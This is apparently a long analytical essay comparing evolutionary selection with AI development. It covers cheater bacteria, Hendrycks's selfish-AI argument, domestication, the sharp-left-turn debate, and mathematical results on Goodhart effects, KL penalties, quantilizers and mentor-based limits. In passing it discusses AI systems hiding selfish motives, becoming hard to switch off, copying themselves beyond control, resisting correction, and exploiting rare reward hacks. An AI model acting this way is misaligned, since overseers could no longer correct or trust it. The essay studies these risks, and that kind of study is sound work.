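The best-known laboratory evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become hardy spores and many others die. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted,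 while others drove themselves extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that cheaters have spread rapidly in repeated experiments, sometimes causing population crashes and extinctions.

An experiment with a fungus that kills aphids gave less certain evidence. In *Manipulating multi-level selection in a fungal entomopathogen reveals social conflicts*, researchers passed the fungus through seven rounds of infection and selected for different kinds of success. Four lines selected for competition within a host died out because they could no longer infect aphids in time. Cheating could explain this, but the researchers inferred it from the failed infections. They also lost six lines from another treatment to bacterial contamination, so laboratory lines can die out for reasons other than cheating.

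There is even less evidence from the wild. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct. These traits are only candidates, and it is hard to rule out other causes for species that died out long ago. Evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but has received little empirical study, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*.

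Cheaters can make a population less resilient without shrinking it much. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* studied yeast in which cooperators make an enzyme that breaks down sugar for everyone. When cheaters spread, the population settled at a size less than 10% smaller than before, because a fairly small fraction of cooperators could feed the rest. But a shock that the original population would have survived could now wipe it out, so measuring only population size would have missed most of the harm.

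### When selection produces cooperation

Selection can also strengthen cooperation. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, researchers mixed equal numbers of cooperating and cheating yeast in ordinary sugar. After a day, cheaters outnumbered cooperators by about seven to three. They then let six lines of the mixture evolve for 200 generations, and the share of cooperators rose in all six. The cooperators had evolved to keep more of the benefits they produced.

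Keeping groups apart can favour cooperation that requires greater sacrifice. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, researchers engineered *E. coli* bacteria to die when exposed to an antibiotic, releasing an enzyme that breaks the drug down for the survivors. Their theory predicts that such sacrifice can evolve if the population divides into well-separated groups, because the benefits then go mainly to other cooperators. If the whole population mixes freely, cheaters get the same protection without dying to provide it.

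Cooperators may also evolve to suppress cheaters. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) reports that this can happen in *Myxococcus xanthus*, the species whose cheaters can cause extinctions.

So the same species can cooperate or collapse, depending on who receives the benefits and whether cheating harms the cheater. *The Meaning of Death* warns against concluding that organisms cooperate for the good of the species. Selection can adapt whole groups in exceptional circumstances, but competition between individuals usually destroys the common good. This supports Millidge's claim that competition can produce kindness, and his caution that it does so only under certain conditions.

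### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems for different jobs, so the systems will vary. Developers reuse old designs, data and code, so traits carry over from one system to the next. Customers will adopt some systems more widely than others. A new version can take minutes rather than decades to make, so AI systems could pass through a vast number of generations within a human lifetime.

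Some traits that spread would be welcome, such as accuracy. Others might only look welcome, because a system can spread as well by persuading its owner that it is useful as by being useful. Hendrycks also imagines two systems that differ in how easily people can switch them off. If one is so embedded in a company's daily work that removing it would be costly, the company will probably keep it and drop the other.

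Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

Hendrycks accepts that evolution has often produced cooperation but doubts that its usual causes would protect people:

- Animals help relatives that share their genes, but AI systems would resemble one another far more than they resemble humans.
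- Favours pay when the recipient can return them, and people may have little to offer a system that outperforms them at everything.
- Competition between groups rewards loyalty within each group, but a group of AI systems might compete better without human members.

Greater intelligence might make AI systems more moral, but Hendrycks thinks relying on this means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the systems will act on them.

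Hendrycks argues that competition already weakens safety, citing the shift from programs such as Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules engineers could inspect, to systems that learn in ways their makers barely understand. This shift shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish. A transparent system could be selfish too.

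### Domestication, and how it could end

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but they point out that friendly dogs meet them too. They trace the tendency towards selfishness to blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors with a purpose in mind.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that processes can be more or less Darwinian. Natural selection usually works through small changes that parents pass to offspring. But AI developers can redesign a system in one leap, copy a rival's invention and predict some of the effects of a change. Above all, they decide which systems to release and which to abandon.

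Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which makes aggression a disadvantage. AI systems also count as domesticated, since GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.

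Domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Breeders can also make mistakes. For most of history they did not know how inheritance worked, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Boudry and Friederich compare this ignorance to the opacity of modern AI. They accept that opacity makes AI harder to control but see no reason why it would favour selfishness in particular.

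They argue that market competition can even make a technology safer, and their main example is aviation. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and regulators and accident investigators also push them to be safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

The airline example shows that competition need not erode safety, but it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Passengers bear much of the risk of flying, crashes are hard to hide, and other airlines can learn when one fails. An AI failure could harm people who never bought the product, and an irreversible one would leave no later market in which customers could punish the company. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that might go wrong.

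A clever system might also realise what its developers are looking for and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They do not rule out a catastrophe caused by deception, but they deny that natural selection would be to blame for it.

AI development would stop resembling domestication if people lost control over which systems are copied. Animals go feral when they escape human control and breed on their own. AI systems might do the same if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and their copies varied and competed for money and computing time. This could happen through an accidental release, or someone could arrange it deliberately. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario in which robots fight inside a walled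 park and the winners use the factory that builds new robots.

AI systems might also take over the design of their successors. Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent systems to plan such changes, so selection would still not be blind. But those plans might not serve people, so the comparison with dogs would no longer be very reassuring.

Control could also weaken gradually, as the house cat example suggests. Managers might keep the formal power to reject a system but feel unable to use it while their rivals benefit from similar systems. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing here than when a buyer can easily refuse.

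### Humans and genetic fitness

Even a careful breeder might produce an animal that behaves well for reasons the breeder didn't intend. Some AI safety researchers think something similar happened in human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors roughly for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on copies of their genes through children and other relatives. Yet most people don't have this as their goal. They enjoy sex and use contraception to avoid pregnancy.

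Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which imagines creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They would never use birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares proposes another test, in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would be horrified, whereas somebody who valued only genetic fitness would be delighted.

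If evolution selected for one result but produced minds that want other things, training might do the same. An AI system could behave well while its options were limited, then pursue different goals once it became more capable. Some researchers call this a "sharp left turn", meaning that the system's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour does not carry over.

Cannell disagrees in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that critics should judge evolution by its results. Cannell estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made animals lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, but they have not. Cannell grants that observers could exist only if their own ancestors had avoided this failure. Contraception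 is thousands of years old, yet the human population grew enormously.

Readers objected that Cannell was measuring the wrong thing, because selection within a species raises a gene's share of the population regardless of the population's size. One commenter imagined a gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes everyone reproduce less, much like selfishness among the grazing animals. Such a gene spreads even if it leads to extinction, while a gene with the opposite effects disappears. Cannell replied that selection also operates between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

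Cannell and his critics are partly answering different questions. Human behaviour has so far produced a great many copies of human genes, as Cannell says, but his critics are right that people do not generally aim at this and often turn down easy chances to do it, such as donating sperm or eggs. Cannell himself hopes that people will eventually move beyond biology, which one commenter took as an example of the misalignment under discussion. Falling birth rates, which Hanson treats as a sign of cultural drift, may yet weaken Cannell's case, but he refuses to count predictions about the future as evidence.

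Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. If a brain makes two small learning adjustments per second, it makes more than a billion in a 20-year generation, while genes are updated only once. Most of what animals learn dies with them. Once humans could pass some of it on through culture, knowledge could accumulate very quickly. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training the model itself, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

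Pope also disputes what contraception shows. A modern adult's brain has been learning from the modern world since birth, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two systems trained on different experiences than one system before and after its release. This weakens contraception as evidence of how a finished AI model would behave in a new situation, but selecting for a result may still fail to make anyone want that result.

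Another objection is that evolution never had one fixed target. Dark peppered moths had the advantage when soot blackened English trees, and pale ones regained it when the air became cleaner. Human ancestors likewise faced selection for many separate desires, including those for sex, status and the care of children, and people still have them. On this view, human motives have survived drastic changes in technology rather well. By contrast, Grafen (2006) argues formally in *Optimization of inclusive fitness* that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. But an animal can act this way without having any idea of fitness.

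A participant in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* pointed out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, so humans may be an unusual example of what evolution produces. Someone worried about AI might reply that humans are still the relevant example, because only humans can understand what selected them and decide to do something else.

### From organisms to trained systems

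Evolutionary suicide requires a population whose members compete and damage something they share. A single training run usually has no such population, since an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one model to improve its score. The grazing example more closely matches an industry in one of Alexander's multipolar traps, where each company wins customers by dropping a safety check while accidents reduce public trust in every company. A rule that penalised any company for dropping the check would work like policing among bacteria.

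For AI training, the human case is useful mainly for showing what can happen. One commenter on Cannell's essay stated the common ground, that a system trained with rewards for some result might come to want that result but won't necessarily do so. How often training goes badly wrong depends on the learning method, and the commenter would not give a general figure without knowing it. For the kind of method they expected future developers to use, they guessed perhaps a 50% chance of catastrophic failure without special precautions. They did not base this guess on evolution, which they considered too different from AI training to help much.

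Pope wants researchers to study the question directly by combining a technique that makes models safer with one that makes them more capable, then measuring whether the safety technique still works. Pope expects most conflicts to be small enough for ordinary engineering to fix, but considers it riskier for AI systems to keep rewriting their own training data, because the feedback could lead them away from human values.

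## Mathematical results on limiting the pursuit of a flawed objective

A single training run adjusts one system against one measure, which makes it easier to describe mathematically than a market or an ecosystem. Suppose each output an AI system could produce has a true value, V, and its proxy score, U, equals that value plus an error, X:

U = V + X

Harder selection always raises U. Whether it also raises V depends mainly on how large the errors can be among the highest-scoring outputs.

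### When harder selection keeps helping

Let V and X be independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now take an output that scores 4. Value and error have the same distribution, so neither deserves more of the credit, and each contributes 2 on average. For any score u,

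average V = u/2.

If the errors vary more than the values do, the real share is smaller. It equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances, so an error with nine times the variance leaves 10% of any gain. But this share does not shrink as scores rise. With equal variances, best-of-n gives these averages:

| Candidates | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
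| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Anyone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed, but choosing from fewer candidates would not improve the result. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 10 would lower the true value from 2.29 to 1.09, and the only benefit would be saving computing time.

A KL penalty has the same drawback here. The policy that best balances proxy score against the penalty multiplies each output's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives an average true value of 1/β, so halving β doubles the average true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if value and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail and value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

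### When errors have heavier tails than value

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Height is light-tailed, so two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall.

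The same thing happens to a proxy score when its errors have heavier tails than the true values. Keep V normal, but let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Someone then accepts only outputs above a minimum score:

| Minimum proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Mild selection helps because it removes outputs that are low in both true value and error. But at a minimum score of 10, nearly all accepted outputs owe their scores to error, because an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 outputs, while a true value above 10 occurs less than once in a hundred billion trillion.

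Kwa and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, average true value returns to its starting level as the minimum score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is only as bad as not optimising at all. It can be catastrophic in the ordinary sense if the outputs with extreme errors are also harmful.

The conclusion reverses if the value is heavy-tailed and the error is normal. Outputs that score above 10 then average nearly 15, and more than 14 of that is real. This is the best case for critics of limits, because a few designs are enormously better than the rest and the proxy can find them. If value and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, half of any gain is still real, because the argument for dividing the gain equally between them doesn't depend on a normal distribution. So heavy tails do harm only when the error's tail is heavier than the value's.

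### What a KL penalty can miss

A KL penalty depends on an average over all outputs, so a very rare change costs little, however extreme it is.

With the heavy-tailed error from the table, a policy could copy the base policy almost all the time, but once in 100,000 outputs choose one whose error exceeds a million. This raises the average proxy score by about 15, while the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With normally distributed error, the same rise in score would require about 56 nats.

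True value would barely change, since 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs would still come from the base policy. At any fixed value of β, a policy can raise its score without limit while its divergence approaches zero by using even rarer and more extreme outputs.

Training may not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still improve true value. They worry more about developers setting a fixed cap on divergence. Under a cap, making a hack more extreme can raise the score without increasing divergence, so training may give up ordinary quality to keep the hack.

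Capping the reward prevents a runaway score but can introduce a new error. For example, investment returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

Light tails are not enough if error depends on value. Suppose V is normal and the proxy scores every output perfectly unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet the very highest scores still go to ordinary outputs with lucky errors. Average true value levels off at 1, whereas independent errors of the same size would let it grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the ordinary outputs.)

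Kwa and colleagues also tested two small, openly available reward models. Most of their tests suggested light tails, and the rest were ambiguous. They then searched for text strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. This result is reassuring about the trick in the example, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Training experiments have found that true quality can still fall under strong optimisation, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between value and error.

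### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Its guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Rank all actions by proxy score and keep the top ones until their base probabilities add up to q.
2. Discard the rest, then multiply the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they sum to 1.
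3. Every action now has either zero probability or at most 1/q times its base probability. Adding up the actions that would cause some event gives

probability under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the base policy ÷ q.

If q is 1% and the base policy causes a certain harm once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the proxy gives harmful actions the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking apples at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each one.

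MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the bound applies to costs as well as probabilities. If an action can have hidden costs but no hidden benefits, a 1% quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the base policy. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. If each of 100 candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that any of them is harmful is at most one in 10,000, so the chance that the selected one is harmful is no higher.

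A KL penalty protects against rare events much less than a quantilizer does. In the earlier example, the base policy produced an error above a million once in 10^18 outputs, and a tiny KL divergence was enough to raise this to once in 100,000. A 1% quantilizer could raise it to at most once in 10^16.

But the same bound also restricts good actions, because it doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones. Suppose the base policy would find a cure for some disease in one attempt out of a billion. A 1% quantilizer would find it in at most one attempt out of ten million, even if the proxy ranks the cure above everything else. To have an even chance of finding it, the quantilizer would need a q of about two in a billion, and the bound would then give no protection against a one-in-a-million harm.

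The guarantee also depends on a safe base policy. If 1% of the base policy's actions are harmful, the top 1% by proxy score could consist entirely of harmful actions, so the bound allows a system that samples from that 1% to cause harm every time it acts. A base policy that imitates people will sometimes imitate fraud or carelessness. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy set of actions would come from.

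Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision carries a one-in-10,000 chance of harm, 10,000 independent decisions carry about a 63% chance of at least one harm, compared with about 1% under the base policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions, with a method whose computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Bounding the risk over the whole sequence avoids multiplying it at each step, but the base policy must still be safe over that sequence.

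Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when this is the best strategy. Let k be the average loss that the proxy fails to count when the system follows the base policy. If hidden losses can be arbitrarily large but there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer guarantees at least

average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q.

For example, let proxy scores follow the standard normal distribution and let k be 0.1:

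| q | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10.0 | −7.33 |

A moderate limit gives the best guarantee in the table. It may not give the best average result, because the 1% quantilizer would do better than the others if its chosen actions happened to have little hidden loss.

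Other assumptions favour other strategies. If hidden losses have a known maximum but hidden benefits do not, either full optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a maximum, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this last case fits open-ended work, where an action may do enormous good or harm. Quantilizers are better suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the demonstrations cover whatever the proxy omits.

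Carey also tested the method in three simple simulated games with deliberately poor proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward, so a full optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true scores than full optimisers in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game. In the other two, quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation, because imitation already avoided most of the damage and extra optimisation could improve little.

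*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general reduction in optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it would weaken a system's planning on every task. It describes a narrower limit, in which outcomes beyond a set time horizon do not affect training. This removes the incentive for long, elaborate schemes without weakening performance on short tasks.

### Satisficing and aspirations

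A simpler idea is to have an agent accept any action that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. But extreme plans can pass the threshold as easily as mild ones, as in the pink-car example. The agent might replace itself with a maximiser, because that would also pass the threshold. According to Arbital, a satisficer may approve of its own mild way of choosing but have no reason to preserve it.

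A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser if its base policy rarely builds one. If the base policy does so once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The protection would weaken if the base policy imitated engineers who often solve problems by running a powerful optimiser.

A threshold can still improve incentives. A reader of *When to use quantilization* imagines a school where teachers' pay keeps rising with their pupils' test scores, which gives every teacher a reason to teach to the test. If the school instead pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who care about their pupils can earn it by teaching well, although weak teachers may still teach to the test. This works because some teachers already share the school's aims, and an AI system might not.

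Aspiration-based agents pursue a target instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) considers agents that must meet targets for several criteria on average, so overshooting counts as a miss. But a risky policy can meet the same average target as a safe one. An investment fund told to return 5% on average could buy a safe bond or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 100% and losing 90%. Adding a target for how much the returns vary would rule out the gamble, but the designer has to think of that criterion in advance.

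### Catastrophe and Goldilocks' Law

Quantilizers limit the damage when the designer can trust ordinary behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for unlimited optimisation to be safe.

In the model, the designer cares about outcomes and expresses these preferences as a proxy reward. The agent learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and depends only on the results, not on how the agent achieved them. True reward ranges from −1 to 1.

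Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

- An uninformed policy uses no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there. The best average true reward that such a policy can achieve is V₀.
- An uninformed objective is unrelated to the designer's wishes, but a highly capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the world. It might rearrange everything to produce some meaningless pattern. The best average true reward from such an objective is V̄, and its standard deviation is σ̄.

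They assume that V₀ is well above V̄, because a highly capable robot with a random goal can do much more damage than one acting at random. They then choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, inclusive, and define performance as catastrophic if average true reward falls below V†. This definition can include reversible outcomes and, if V† is close to V₀, results only slightly worse than doing nothing useful.

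Theorem 1 gives the minimum information the proxy must contain about the true reward if an unlimited optimiser is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

D is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets. It is large when safe outcomes are very rare. p is the chance that a capable agent succeeds when it tries to bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the possible worlds.

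A simplified case shows the reason for dividing by p. There are 1,000 possible worlds, each with its own list of achievable outcomes. The designer doesn't know which world is real, but the agent will find out and choose the outcome on that world's list with the highest proxy reward. The proxy is reliable only if a safe outcome has the highest proxy reward on nearly every list, so the designer must supply information about nearly all 1,000 worlds.

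The bound varies widely with its inputs. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer then needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion comparisons. If p is one half, the minimum falls to 8 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more than 4 billion bits, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

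Their second main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited optimisation. The agent begins with P₀, which gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, then chooses new probabilities P to maximise

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence of P from P₀.

This is the same KL penalty as before, with λ equal to 1/β. At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀ and earns V₀. As λ increases, the agent puts more probability on policies with high proxy rewards.

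For the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy from a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise:

proxy reward = η × true reward + noise.

A small enough η keeps the information below any chosen limit. But as λ rises from zero, average true value initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the policies in P₀. This rate is positive if some of those policies are sometimes better than others. A little optimisation therefore beats an uninformed policy even when the proxy contains very little information.

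Goldilocks' Law alone does not show that the limited agent also beats an unlimited one. That requires Theorem 1 as well. If its conditions hold and the proxy contains less information than the theorem requires, then

unlimited optimiser < V† ≤ V₀ < suitably limited optimiser.

In an invented example of this, the base policy chooses among three actions. It takes a normal action 50% of the time, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. It takes a better action 49.99% of the time, with a true value of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 1. The remaining 0.01% of the time, it takes a disastrous hack, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 5.

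| λ | Average proxy reward | Average true value | Chance of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 34% |
| 3 | 4.87 | −0.94 | 97% |

A λ of 1 gives a higher average true value than no optimisation, and a much higher one than a λ of 3. The proxy reward rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect when true value starts to fall. If the hack were irreversible, even its 0.8% chance at the best λ in the table might be unacceptable, so a limit that raises average true value can still be too weak for safety.

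Theorem 1 depends on very strong assumptions. It treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one poisoned river is bad learns nothing about other poisoned rivers. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes may all be impossible in the same worlds. But a broad group such as "the software works and nobody is hurt" might be achievable in most worlds, which would raise p and greatly reduce the bound. An AI system that already understands human concepts could also generalise between groups. The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is achievable, although people often base their wishes on familiar possibilities.

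Designers can also correct an objective after watching the agent, and the agent can ask them when it is unsure. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce risk without giving up capability. It helps only if there is still time to correct the objective after a mistake and the agent accepts the change.

Goldilocks' Law proves that some proxy and some λ will work, but it doesn't prove that every proxy has a useful setting. A proxy that favours the wrong common behaviour can do harm from the start, as in Wahi's second five-output example. The guaranteed improvement may also be very small, and the theorem gives no way to find the best λ without measuring true value.

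### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) limit an agent's pursuit of new schemes rather than its everyday effort. The agent receives real rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world includes the possibility of a huge penalty, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little more to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose.

Trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems, take over when the agent's predicted future value falls to −1 or lower. They also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. A random takeover begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

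A larger L makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever. Its predicted value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). If L is 1,999, a 0.1% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent call on a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at nearly every step. They also prove that it will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple event. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, the guarantee requires

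L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant. Nobody needs to list the possible disasters in advance, because the guarantee covers every event that is simple enough. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, it does not weaken merely because the agent makes more decisions. But each extra bit in the description doubles the required L, and a 100-bit description would need an L of at least 10^30, even before including the constant.

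The drawback is that the agent cannot distinguish good new actions from bad ones. If curing a disease required a simple new kind of action that no mentor would take, the agent would not take it either. More adventurous mentors would allow more discoveries, but the guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves. The ideal agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it might build a successor without these restrictions, leaving the mentors unable to stop it.

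### Choosing a limit without knowing the errors

These results disagree about limits because they make different assumptions about errors and base policies:

| Situation | Effect of a limit |
|---|---|
| Independent normal value and error | Lowers average true value |
| Independent value with a heavier tail than the error | Lowers average true value, sometimes greatly |
| Independent error with a heavier tail than the value | Can raise average true value |
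| Quantilizer with unlimited hidden losses and no hidden benefits | Can raise guaranteed value, but makes rare excellent actions hard to reach |
| Goldilocks' Law combined with Theorem 1 | The right limit raises average true value above both extremes |
| Golden Handcuffs | Prevents simple new disasters, but also blocks good actions that mentors would never take |

A developer who knew which row applied could choose accordingly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know which row applies. Developers use a proxy because they cannot write down exactly what people want, and for the same reason they cannot measure the distribution of the proxy's errors or find the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful.

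Maier and colleagues add that training never fully achieves even the stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data are incomplete and training stops before finding the best solution. They expect the remaining errors to grow in the many respects that the proxy leaves out, and they expect a capable agent to resist correction because correction would lower its score. They therefore want to limit optimisation before the danger becomes visible, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

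Their argument is a good reason for caution but does not prove that harmful errors are the default. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown that general-purpose AI falls in a harmful one. Early stopping also leaves more of the ordinary training error that they count as part of the problem. If the dangerous point is impossible to locate, a developer cannot be sure that a given limit comes before it or avoids discarding most of the benefit.

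Under uncertainty, stopping early can still be the better choice when stopping too late could do more harm than stopping too soon. A developer that stops too soon can resume training after finding a better way to measure true value, but one that continues too long may cause an irreversible failure. This reasoning is much weaker for mistakes that an engineer can notice and reverse, because making them may be the easiest way to learn where the proxy fails.

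## Economic models of learning by trial when some errors are permanent

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people learn to be safe mainly by making mistakes and recovering from them. A rule against trying anything until someone proves it safe prevents this learning, and so can leave people in more danger. This is the strongest case against restraining AI, because it shares the goal of safety with the case for limits.

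### Learning safety from mistakes

Wildavsky compared two strategies. "Anticipation" means predicting dangers and preventing them in advance, usually through central regulation. "Resilience" means letting many people try things, noticing what goes wrong and recovering quickly. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, sets out the three principles behind Wildavsky's preference for resilience:

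1. Nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do.
2. The same things bring both safety and harm, so people who ban something for its dangers also lose whatever protection it gives.
3. A whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. If regulators shield every part, the whole cannot adapt when a new danger arrives.

Wildavsky therefore wanted regulators to ask whether a technology does more good than harm, instead of whether it does any harm. He thought American injury law showed the problem with considering only harm. As courts made it easier to sue, doctors ordered unnecessary tests and companies withheld useful products, which used up money that could have bought more safety elsewhere.

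The think tank AEI (2024) used this argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

Someone who considers AI very dangerous can also accept Wildavsky's reasoning. If a weak AI system deceives a customer, engineers can study the deception before a stronger system does serious harm in the same way. A developer who releases nothing for years might first discover the problem in the stronger system.

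Wildavsky's evidence was that rich countries are healthier and cope better with disasters, and that society has become safer even while adopting new hazards. He inferred that the safety benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because scientists discovered many hazards that already existed, and governments improved health partly by monitoring it, which is a form of anticipation. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, and notes that the people harmed by a trial may not be the ones who benefit.

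Wildavsky himself allowed exceptions. He accepted anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, also wrote that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, its people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

Resilience also depends on backups that do not all fail together. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably share its faults, so they would be poor backups for one another.

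### The arithmetic of final errors

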